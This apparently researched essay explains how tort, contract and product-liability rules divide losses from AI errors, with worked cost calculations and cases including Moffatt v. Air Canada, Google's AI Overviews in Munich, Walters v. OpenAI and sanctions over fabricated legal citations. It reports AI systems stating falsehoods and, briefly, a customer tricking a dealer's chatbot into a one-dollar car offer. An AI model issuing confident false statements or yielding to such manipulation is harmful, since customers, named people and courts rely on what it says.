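# Who pays when AI makes a mistake: dividing liability among developers, deployers, merchants and consumers

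## The parties, the legal rules and the economic tests

Liability for artificial intelligence (AI) errors is the set of legal rules, contract terms and commercial practices that courts and companies use to decide who bears the loss when an AI system gives wrong advice, buys the wrong thing or injures someone. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that under current American tort law (the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract), an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be a defendant or compensate a victim. A person or company must therefore bear the loss, and there are usually several candidates.

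Suppose a woman asks a shopping app to order a new battery for her electric bicycle. The app uses an AI agent, a system that takes actions for someone without getting approval for each step. The agent misreads a product page and pays $200 for a battery of the wrong voltage. The developer is the company that built the AI model behind the app and makes it available to others. The deployer is the business that runs the app and uses the model as an agent. The merchant is the seller, which may use no AI at all. The bank and card network that carry the payment are intermediaries. The consumer is the woman, who uses the app for private purposes. One company can fill several of these roles, and the developer is often also the deployer.

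The consumer bears the $200 loss at first. If the merchant takes the battery back, it pays for the return and has an opened box to resell. If it refuses, she can dispute the payment, and her bank may reverse it. This reversal, called a chargeback, is usually at the merchant's expense. The deployer might refund her to keep her as a customer and then seek the money from the developer, if their contract allows. Now suppose she fits the battery, it catches fire, and the fire does $100,000 of damage to her neighbour's house. The neighbour bought nothing and agreed to no terms of service, so refund policies do not cover him and he depends on the general law.

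The victim bears a loss unless a rule shifts it to someone else. Steven Shavell's survey *Liability for Accidents* (2005) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. Courts rarely shift small losses, because a victim sues only when suing costs less than the loss. In one of Shavell's examples, an injurer could spend $1 on care to reduce the chance of a $100 harm from certainty to 1%, but a lawsuit would cost the victim $200. No victim sues, so the injurer doesn't spend the dollar and the harm happens every time. If victims did sue, the injurer would take care and the expected total cost would be $4 instead of $100. A consumer with a $200 loss is in much the same position, so refunds, chargebacks and company guarantees matter more to her than most of tort law.

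### The legal routes

The consumer can first seek damages under contract. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Lecture III* of *The Common Law* (1881) that someone who breaks a promise pays damages he agreed to in advance, whereas someone who commits a tort pays for a harm "which he has never consented to bear". The consumer has contracts with the deployer and the merchant, and the deployer has one with the developer. Nguyen and colleagues expect the developer and deployer to divide liability mostly by contract, since both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate before the harm or in a settlement after it.

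Negligence, the ordinary rule in tort, is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. An American claimant generally has to show a duty of care, a breach of it, factual causation, a close enough legal connection between the breach and the injury, and damage. European lawyers call roughly the same rule fault-based liability. AI makes the legal connection harder to prove. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in answer to a new input, and that a user cannot predict the steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. If neither could foresee how the harm came about, the victim may go uncompensated. This is less of a problem where errors are frequent, because a developer may know that one order in a hundred will go wrong without knowing which one. *Acting with AI* accepts that such general foresight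 helps to establish a duty of care, but leaves open how to divide the fault.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took reasonable care. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, reports that courts generally reserve it for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, and argues against the requirement that they be uncommon. Nguyen and colleagues report that almost half of American adults had used generative AI chatbots by June 2026, so a court that applied this requirement could refuse strict liability for an AI product however dangerous it was. European countries apply strict liability to a scattered list of cases. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, mention the keepers of animals and the operators of nuclear plants and aircraft, and add that legislators often limit the kinds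 or amounts of damages in exchange.

Product liability holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product. It lies between negligence and strict liability, because the victim does not have to prove carelessness but does have to prove a defect. The European directive of 1985 defined a defect as a lack of the safety that consumers are entitled to expect. Some scholars therefore regard product liability as in effect a fault rule, as Buiten and colleagues note. The battery example raises a further problem, because the battery itself may be sound and any defect may lie in the software that chose it.

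Vicarious liability makes one party pay for wrongs done by someone acting on its behalf, such as an employee. An employer can owe damages under it without having been careless. Legal scholars have compared a deployer that hands work to an AI agent with such an employer, but the doctrine requires a wrong by the person who did the work, and an AI system cannot legally commit one. A court would have to extend the doctrine or ask whether the system's conduct would have been a wrong if a human had done the same thing.

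Compensation also depends on the kind of loss. The neighbour's burnt wall is property damage, which tort law readily compensates. The consumer's $200 is pure economic loss, a financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) lists pure economic loss among the harms that the tort system does not easily remedy, so the consumer will do better with a contract claim.

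### Splitting one award

Suppose the neighbour sues for his $100,000. The jury clears the merchant and the consumer. It assigns 60% of the fault to the developer, for releasing an agent that confuses voltages, and 30% to the deployer, for leaving out a compatibility check. It assigns the remaining 10% to the neighbour, who kept paint thinner against the shared wall.

Under comparative fault, the neighbour bears his own share of the loss and can claim $90,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, which some American states keep, he gets nothing, because any fault by the victim bars the claim. Many states combine the two rules. They reduce the claim in proportion to the victim's fault, but bar it once his share reaches 50% or 51%.

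The rule between the defendants matters most when one of them cannot pay:

| Rule between the defendants | Most he can collect from the developer | Most he can collect from the deployer | What he gets if the developer is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability: each owes only its own share | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability: either may have to pay the whole award | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
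| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $90,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

The victim never collects more than $90,000 in all. A deployer that pays the whole sum may seek $60,000 back from the developer, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt. Joint and several liability therefore puts the risk of a bankrupt defendant on the other defendants, while several liability puts it on the victim. The usual argument for joint and several liability is that a mostly innocent victim should not suffer because one wrongdoer cannot pay. But a defendant with little fault and enough money can end up paying nearly all the damages. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a wealthy defendant with 1% of the fault owes $99,000 because the defendant with 98% has much less money.

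### When a precaution is due

None of these rules defines reasonable care for a jury. The best-known test comes from a harbour accident. In January 1944 a tug's deckhand and a "harbormaster" employed by another company, the Grace Line, checked the mooring lines of a row of barges in New York and then cast off a line. The barges drifted away, and one of them, the *Anna C*, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her. She sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left twenty-one hours earlier and nobody was on board to notice the leak.

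In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. He compared three quantities: the probability of the accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand held that it was fair to require an attendant on board during working hours, because the January days were short and the harbour was busy in wartime. The barge's owner could recover in full for the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented, but the barge's owner, the Grace Line and the tug's owner each had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. The case resembles an AI dispute because it involves several careless parties, including the victim, and a company that is responsible for its employee's conduct.

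Suppose the shopping app has ten thousand users, and each faces a 1% chance per year of a $200 error. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.01 × $200, or $20,000 a year. The developer, the merchant and the users can each reduce it.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Errors removed | Loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Developer repairs the model | $5,000 | 80% | $4,000 | $9,000 |
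| Merchant adds a confirmation screen | $3,000 | 50% | $10,000 | $13,000 |
| Users check each order, at $1 per user | $10,000 | 90% | $2,000 | $12,000 |
| Users check each order, at 20 cents per user | $2,000 | 90% | $2,000 | $4,000 |

A precaution seldom removes the whole risk, so economists compare its cost with how much it reduces the expected loss. By this test, every party is negligent if none of them acts. The developer could spend $5,000 to prevent $16,000 in expected losses, the merchant could spend $3,000 to prevent $10,000, and a user could spend $1 to prevent $1.80. But it would be wasteful for all of them to act. Once the developer has repaired the model, only $4,000 of expected loss remains. If the merchant's screen still catches half of the errors, it now costs $3,000 to prevent $2,000 in losses, and a user's check costs $1 to prevent 36 cents. Whether one party is negligent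 therefore depends on what the others have done.

### The cheapest precaution

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply. If a check costs each user $1, that party is the developer, whose repair brings the total cost down to $9,000. If a check costs 20 cents, it is the users, who can bring the total down to $4,000. The least-cost avoider changes when a check costs 70 cents per user, or about two minutes of time valued at $20 an hour. Courts cannot measure the value of a shopper's attention that precisely, so in practice they would have to use rough estimates to decide which party is likely to be cheaper for a whole class of cases.

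The test applies to fewer cases than its popularity suggests. Shavell traces it to early and less formal work, such as Guido Calabresi's, and points out that it assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Often the best result requires both parties to take precautions. If the merchant's screen cost $1,500 instead of $3,000, it would be worth adding to the developer's repair, for a total of $8,500.

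Buiten and colleagues examine what happens when courts cannot tell which party was careless and divide the loss equally. If one party's care can replace the other's, equal shares weaken both parties' incentive to take care. A repair that cost $9,000 and prevented $16,000 of losses would be worth making, but a developer that paid for only half the losses would save $8,000 and so would not make it. The problem is worse when both parties' care is essential. A self-driving car needs both reliable sensors and working software, so a supplier that doubts the other will be careful has little reason to be careful itself.

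They propose charging each party for the extra risk that its carelessness adds. Suppose that an accident costs €1 million, and that its probability is 3% if both parties take care and 5% if either does not. Carelessness accounts for two fifths of the 5% risk, so each party owes €400,000 after an accident. Both have the right incentive, and the total of €800,000 is still less than the harm. The paper concedes that a court would have to know both probabilities to apply the scheme.

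### How much of the activity

After the developer's repair, errors still cost $4,000 a year. This is the residual cost, the loss that remains after sensible precautions. Negligence and strict liability differ mainly in who bears it, and Shavell's model shows why that matters. Let *x* be the amount an injurer spends on care each time he does something risky, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm it would cause. The best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)h*. A strictly liable injurer pays for both the care and the expected harm, so he chooses that level. An injurer under a negligence rule chooses the same level if courts set the standard there, because meeting it frees him from liability.

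The two rules differ in how often they lead the injurer to engage in the activity. If engaging in it *z* times brings a benefit of *b(z)*, the gain to society is *b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)*. A strictly liable injurer stops when doing it once more is worth less than *x + p(x)h*. Under negligence, he continues until it is worth less than *x*, because he does not pay for accidents that happen despite his care. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates this with careful motorists who go for a drive on a whim because they do not pay for the pedestrians whom even careful drivers hit. A company that deploys a competent but fallible agent for every conceivable task is in the same position.

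But the victim's activity matters too. Pedestrians who know that drivers will pay have no reason to walk less, and shoppers who are fully compensated for the agent's mistakes will let it place orders that they would do better to place themselves. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can lead both sides to the right level of activity, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity it is more important to restrain. Buiten and colleagues add that the activity may benefit third parties. If an AI tool detects diseases better than doctors do, a developer that pays for every error but receives only part of the benefit will supply too little of the tool.

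Under strict liability a court has to know only how large the harm was, whereas under negligence it also has to work out what care was due and what care the defendant took. This favours strict liability where judges cannot easily understand the technology. Li and colleagues argue that often only the developer can accurately assess the risks of its own design, and they would hold developers strictly liable and most operators liable only for fault. They would not extend strict liability to risks that nobody could have predicted given the state of the art, because the threat of liability can hardly deter unforeseeable mistakes.

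### When prices undo the rule

Some of the cost of AI errors reaches users through prices, whichever party is liable. Suppose the repair costs 50 cents per user and the remaining errors cost an average of 40 cents per user. Under strict liability, a developer in a competitive market adds 90 cents to its price and pays for the errors. Under negligence, it adds 50 cents, and users bear the average loss of 40 cents. For a user who knows the risk and cares only about the average cost, the total is 90 cents under either rule.

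The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if parties can bargain without cost and know the risk, they will agree on the cheapest precaution whatever the law says about liability, so the law determines only who pays whom. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and checking an order costs each user 20 cents. The developer could offer each of its ten thousand users a 30-cent discount for checking. Each user would come out 10 cents ahead, and the developer would spend $5,000, made up of $3,000 on discounts and $2,000 on the remaining errors, instead of the $9,000 it pays if it repairs the model. But it would have to find out whether all those users checked their orders before they clicked. Li and colleagues give similar reasons to doubt that such bargains will work along the AI supply chain, where the parties know very different things about the system and some victims have no contract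 with any of them.

Much depends on what buyers know. Suppose users think errors are only a quarter as common as they are. Under negligence, the app then seems to cost 60 cents, so someone who values it at 75 cents will buy it and lose 15 cents on average. Under strict liability, the price includes the full 90 cents, so the same person does not buy it. In Shavell's example, diners who underestimate the risk of food poisoning eat out too often unless the price of the meal includes that risk. He makes an exception for harms that money cannot repair, such as death, because people who misjudge the risk will still take risks they would not want.

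Even if users know how often agents err on average, a developer that repairs its model cannot charge more for it when users cannot tell a good agent from a bad one. Without liability, no developer makes the repair, and users each bear a $2 loss that a 90-cent repair would have prevented. Selling guarantees would not fully solve this because, as Shavell observes, they look overpriced to people who underestimate the risk, so those who need them most tend not to buy them.

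Neither prices nor bargaining protect the neighbour. He buys nothing whose price could fall to reflect the danger, and he could not have bargained in advance with every cyclist who might move in next door. When the victim is a stranger, the legal rule therefore determines both who pays for the harm and whether anyone takes care to prevent it.

### Who can pay and who can spread the loss

A judgment-proof party has too little money or insurance to pay the damages it owes, so the threat of damages does little to deter it. For example, a start-up with $2 million in assets might run an AI agent that has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $50 million disaster. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the company can lose only its $2 million, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. It will turn down a $100,000 precaution that would remove the danger. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus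 Regulation of Safety*, counts inability to pay and the chance that nobody sues among the factors that decide between liability and direct safety regulation.

Compulsory insurance is a partial answer. It gets victims paid, but Buiten and colleagues warn that an insured company has less reason to be careful. This effect is smaller when the insurer can observe the company's precautions and charges lower premiums for better ones. To do this, insurers of AI systems would need some way to inspect those systems.

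A separate argument, loss spreading, favours placing liability on the party that can turn one person's large loss into a small charge on many. Li and colleagues think that developers, like traditional manufacturers, tend to be better at this than victims, because they usually have assets and can add the expected cost to their prices. According to Shavell's survey, however, victims can also spread the loss if they can buy fairly priced accident insurance, and the law should then focus mainly on incentives. This objection is stronger for house fires, which the victim's insurance probably covers, than for wrong orders placed by software.

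Spreading also works best when losses are independent. If ten thousand users each face a separate 1% risk of a $200 error each year, the developer can expect about a hundred errors and budget for $20,000 with some confidence. A 1% annual chance that a faulty update makes the agent fail every user once has the same expected loss, but the developer would owe $2 million in a single year and nothing in most others. Buiten and colleagues expect many AI risks to be correlated in this way. A developer that looked well able to spread losses can turn out to be judgment-proof when such a failure happens.

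### Fairness

Many people would reject a purely economic answer, and the law has never relied on one alone. One principle of fairness is that whoever creates a risk and profits from it should bear the harm it causes. Buiten and colleagues describe this as the typical rationale for strict liability in European law. It is a plausible reason to hold the developer or the deployer liable instead of the neighbour, who gained nothing from the agent. It is less helpful for dividing liability among the developer, deployer and merchant, since all three profit from the same order, and the consumer also benefits by saving herself some trouble.

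Another principle places the loss on whoever acted. Holmes reports the argument that the defendant should bear the loss because he chose to act, while the victim did nothing. He rejects this as a general rule because it would make people answerable for every remote consequence of anything they did. His objection has some force in an AI supply chain, where the principle would apply to dozens of companies that act before an agent places an order, from the suppliers of training data to the provider of cloud servers.

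Fairness and cost can also conflict. When a check costs 20 cents, users are by far the cheapest avoiders, and leaving the $200 losses with them would give them good reason to check their orders. But the developer would keep its revenue and pay nothing for an error its own model made. Anyone defending this result must believe that preventing losses matters more than who profited from the risk, and that users will check once the loss is theirs. The calculation relies on that second claim without establishing it.

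## The business answers for its chatbot: Moffatt v. Air Canada

In February 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Canada, had to decide in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* whether a passenger should have checked an answer from the airline's chatbot. The passenger had lost a few hundred dollars, and the tribunal held the airline liable for the loss.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked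 to another page of the site, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip.

Moffatt paid C$794.98 for the flight out and, a few days later, C$845.38 for the flight back. An Air Canada representative had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the representative mentioned whether passengers could apply after travelling. Moffatt applied on 17 November. After months of emails, a representative conceded in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not refund the difference.

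Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and that its tariff, the airline's standard terms, protected it. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. He replied that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on it. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) attributes the quoted words to the airline, but they are Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline never explained.

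### The elements of the claim

Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, a tort that lets people recover for careless false statements even when their loss is purely economic. The claimant must prove five elements.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was a consumer buying its service. Someone who read the same answer with no plan to fly with the airline would probably have had a weaker claim.

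*A false or misleading statement.* The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy, and the airline's own representative had admitted as much.

Rivers's reasoning on carelessness is thin. Air Canada disclosed nothing about the chatbot, so he had no evidence of how it was built or tested. He still found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, and observed that it could not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. An airline that had tested thousands of answers and missed this one might have had a good defence. If tribunals infer carelessness from the wrong answer alone, they are in effect applying strict liability.

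Moffatt had to show that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. Rivers accepted that he had, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one section of the site was accurate and another was not. This requirement also protects businesses against opportunists. A customer who tricks a car dealer's chatbot into offering a new car for a dollar can hardly claim to have relied on the offer.

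Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put claimants where they would have been without the false statement. On this evidence, Moffatt would have stayed home and kept the money rather than fly at the last minute at full fare. Rivers instead awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate. That difference was the discount the chatbot had described, so the award had much the same effect as enforcing the chatbot's answer as a promise.

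The tribunal set damages at C$650.88. Based on the fares and taxes listed in its decision, the correct figure is C$670.88, but two arithmetic errors each lowered the award by C$10. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. The tribunal did not deduct a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted.

### How much weight the decision carries

The tariff defence failed because Air Canada described its terms without submitting them to the tribunal. A better-prepared company could argue that its contract excludes such refunds, and the decision does not settle whether that argument would succeed. Business Law Today, a publication of the American Bar Association, notes that this was not a court decision, and Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* puts the tribunal's limit for small claims at C$5,000. In a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada,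 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

*Moffatt* may not be a case about AI. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* observes that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI, and Barry Sookman's blog post *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The type of chatbot affects where a claimant must look for carelessness. If the chatbot followed a script, a person wrote the sentence about the 90 days and got it wrong. If a generative model composed the sentence, the claimant has to find the carelessness in how the airline chose, tested or supervised the tool.

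Later rulings have done little to fill these gaps. The best-known decisions of 2025 and 2026 on false AI answers, from Georgia, Munich and Berlin, concern reputation, trademarks and unfair competition. None decides whether a merchant must honour a discount or refund that its chatbot promised, and in June 2026 Schneier still relied on *Moffatt* for that point. One likely reason is that such sums are seldom worth suing over in an ordinary court, whereas Moffatt could pursue C$880 in writing and without a lawyer, for a C$125 fee that the airline then had to refund.

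### The case for charging the business

The economic argument for the result is that the business is usually the least-cost avoider. Suppose an airline pays an employee $2,000 to compare 200 chatbot answers about fares with its written policies, at $10 an answer. If 20,000 customers each spend two minutes checking for themselves, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the checks take about $13,000 worth of their time. The airline also knows its policy, whereas a customer who finds two conflicting statements has to guess or telephone.

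Holding the airline liable is also fair, and this is clearer here than in a long supply chain. The airline chose to put a chatbot on its website, presumably to save on staff, and it kept the full fare that the passenger paid partly because of the chatbot's wrong answer.

Most people probably find the comparison with an employee convincing. If a call-centre worker had given Moffatt the same advice, few would doubt that Air Canada should pay. Schneier argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because companies would otherwise have a perverse reason to replace people with software that is cheaper and also excuses them from its mistakes. Rivers treated the chatbot's answer as the airline's own statement, like a sentence on a static page, so he did not need to extend vicarious liability to software.

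A chatbot can create more liability for a business than a badly informed employee can, because it can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks, while the employee misleads only the customers they deal with.

### Objections from the business's side

A business that rents its model from a developer cannot repair the model, but it can have the chatbot display the text of its policies instead of paraphrasing them, pass refund questions to a person, or test the answers to common questions after each update. It may also be able to recover some of what it pays customers from its supplier, if their contract allows. If none of these measures is worth its cost, the business can honour the occasional wrong answer and treat the payments as an operating cost.

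Small firms have a stronger objection to being held liable. Suppose an update causes a travel agency's chatbot to promise 1,000 customers a refund of C$650 that the agency does not offer. If all of them rely on the promise, the agency owes C$650,000, which may be more than it has. It has no staff who could audit a language model, and perhaps no insurance for such a loss. But its customers are even less able to audit the model, and they have no contract with the developer that would let them demand a better one. A small firm can also publish a plain list of questions and answers instead, though it may then have to do without a service whose mistakes larger competitors can afford.

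The objection that customers can check for themselves was fairly strong in *Moffatt*, because the correct policy was one click away and hundreds of dollars depended on it. Rivers could have considered whether Moffatt was partly at fault, but he made no deduction, reasoning that customers should not have to double-check one part of a company's website against another. That reasoning is persuasive when the chatbot's answer gives no sign of doubt, because a customer has no more reason to check the answer than to check the linked page. It would have been less persuasive if the airline had warned that the chatbot could not confirm refunds.

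### Google's summaries in Munich

Two years later, a German court rejected the checking argument in a case where the error harmed a publisher rather than the readers who could check it. The judgment of 28 May 2026 by LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that a generative model writes above the search results. In January, the publisher had found that a search for its online shop together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested, produced a summary that began with "Yes". The summary linked the publisher and its subsidiary to subscription traps and to companies with which they had no connection. The first source listed, an article by a law firm, mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

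The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they resubmitted the complaint through its online form. A similar summary still appeared on 10 February, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

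Google relied on 2013 and 2018 decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about autocomplete suggestions and ordinary search results. Under those decisions, a search engine has to act only once it learns of a violation, and for links only if the violation is obvious, because it cannot vet every page it finds. The Munich court held that the summaries were different because they were Google's own content. They reworded and reordered the material and, above all, contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google could check a summary against its sources, even though it cannot verify everything on the internet. The court added that the publishers would otherwise have had a gap in their protection, since they could not sue the linked websites for claims those sites had never made.

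At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that whoever makes a statement normally remains liable for it even if further research could disprove it. It cited press cases about people who read only the front page. The summary was complete in itself and, as the court read it, contained no indication that it might be unreliable. If every user had to verify the summary, it would also lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

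There is another reason to reject the argument here. In *Moffatt*, the customer stood to gain from checking, but a person who reads that a publisher is a fraud and buys a book elsewhere loses very little, so they have hardly any reason to protect the publisher by opening the links.

The ruling against Google is narrower than headlines suggest. The court ordered Google not to repeat the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awarded no damages. German courts can grant such an order without proof of fault, so the judgment does not establish that Google would have to compensate the publishers for lost sales. The court also did not decide whether Google must check summaries before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained and Google had not compared the text with its sources. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that the duty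 to check a summary after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the finding that the words were Google's own.

The judgment is also provisional. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview content* reports that the company plans to appeal on the ground that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors". Google could cite a decision of 1 June 2026, in which a regional court in Berlin declined to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial communication because users understand them as digests of other people's websites. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so both rulings can stand, but they rest on opposite views of how ordinary users understand the summaries.

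Such liability could also make the service worse. TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* points out that Google's safest course would be to program its AI to write nothing negative about any person or company, which wouldn't help someone checking whether an email is a phishing attempt. Schneier, who welcomes the ruling, estimates from a 10% error rate and five trillion searches a year that the summaries contain about 16,000 errors every second. This figure assumes a summary for every search, and he accepts that most of the errors are harmless, but even a small fraction of them would be too many to review by hand.

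### What the warnings did in Walters v. OpenAI

A Georgia court ruled for the developer, OpenAI, in a defamation case. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group, and gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT's summary falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason dismissed the claim without a trial.

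Riehl had seen repeated warnings from OpenAI that ChatGPT could give inaccurate information. AEI, an American think tank, notes that during the conversation ChatGPT also displayed notices that it could not open the link and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. Riehl knew from experience that the program sometimes made things up, and within 90 minutes he had established that it had done so here. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives the disclaimers and Riehl's admission that he did not believe the output as reasons for the dismissal. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the text as a statement of fact, so in law it did not defame Walters.

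Walters faced other obstacles besides the warnings. Eric Goldman's blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the judge's findings that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and that he had conceded he suffered no actual damage. Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a product it knew would invent facts. The judge answered that this would amount to strict liability, because a developer would then have to pay for every mistake its language model made, however careful the developer had been.

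Walters also argued that OpenAI's repeated warnings about unreliability proved that it knew it was circulating falsehoods, as Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports. The argument has some force, since a company cannot easily claim to be surprised by an error that it predicts on every screen. But knowing that some answers will be false is different from knowing that a particular one is, and the judge found that OpenAI had made substantial efforts to reduce errors.

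| | *Moffatt* | Munich | *Walters* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffered from the error | The customer who read the answer | Two companies named in the summary | A radio host named in the answer |
| Warning | None mentioned, but a link to the correct page | None in the summary, as the court read it | Repeated disclaimers and notices in the conversation |
| Did the reader believe it? | Yes | The court considered ordinary users, who had no reason to doubt it | No |
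| Was fault necessary? | Yes, and the tribunal found it | No, because the publishers sought only an order to stop | Yes, and Walters had no evidence of it |
| Result | C$650.88 in damages | Injunction | Claim dismissed |

These cases do not establish that a disclaimer always protects a company. In *Walters* it mattered because the one person who read the answer had heeded it. Goldman's blog argues that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, there is no point in bringing any. A person whose reputation suffers never agreed to the disclaimer, and the next reader may not have noticed it. The point may come up again on appeal in the Munich case. TCI Rechtsanwälte found a note in small grey type at the end of Google's summaries saying that AI responses may include mistakes, but could not tell from the judgment whether the note was there in January. The firm thinks a prominent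 warning at the top might help Google and doubts that the existing one is enough.

A case with real losses would be a better test. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) describes a Minnesota suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company with 200 employees, over an AI platform's false statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result. If so, those customers believed the statement despite any warnings on the screen.

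The effect of a warning on a merchant's chatbot should depend on how specific the warning is. A customer who reads a general notice that answers may contain mistakes still doesn't know which answer to doubt. If that notice were enough to defeat a claim like Moffatt's, the airline could add one line of text and lose most of its reason to correct the chatbot. The airline could prevent the loss by stating beside the answer that only the fare rules page is binding and that it gives no refunds after travel. But if it knows enough to write that notice, it could correct the answer instead.

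### California's bar on blaming the machine

California has legislated against the defence that Rivers found remarkable. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers both an airline that runs a chatbot and the company that built the model.

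The statute removes a defence without creating a new ground of liability. A claimant must still prove every element of an ordinary claim, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. OpenAI would probably have won *Walters* under the statute too, because its case depended on Riehl's disbelief and the lack of evidence of negligence or damage.

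A company may not argue that its chatbot acted by itself, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer. With a generative model, both arguments can rest on the fact that no person wrote the text, so the barred defense could partly return as an argument about foreseeability. California's courts will have to decide whether it is enough that an airline could foresee some wrong answers about fares, even if it could not foresee the one that caused the loss.

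## The professional answers for work done with AI: fabricated court citations

Courts expect lawyers to check an AI model's answers, although the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not expect a passenger to check a chatbot's. When a lawyer files a brief citing cases that an AI model invented, courts hold the lawyer responsible, and none of the orders described here requires the model's developer to pay anything.

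The best-known order on fabricated citations is *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. Two lawyers for a passenger suing the airline Avianca had relied on six cases that ChatGPT made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. The main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. Castel made the two lawyers and their firm jointly and severally liable for a $5,000 penalty. He also required them to write to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

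Rule 11, like negligence, requires fault. But a citation to a nonexistent case nearly proves fault, because anyone who had looked for the case would have failed to find it. Inferring carelessness from the error alone is therefore much safer here than it was in *Moffatt*.

Lawyers who blamed their software have had little success. One in Texas first blamed a research tool in Westlaw, a legal database. According to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing*, he later realised that ChatGPT had altered his real citations when he pasted in a draft for it to improve the writing. The court struck his motion anyway. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a lawyer had used CoCounsel, Westlaw's own AI assistant, and a federal appeals court said that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted suppliers. A 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's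 *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) supports that view, having found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in AI research systems made for lawyers.

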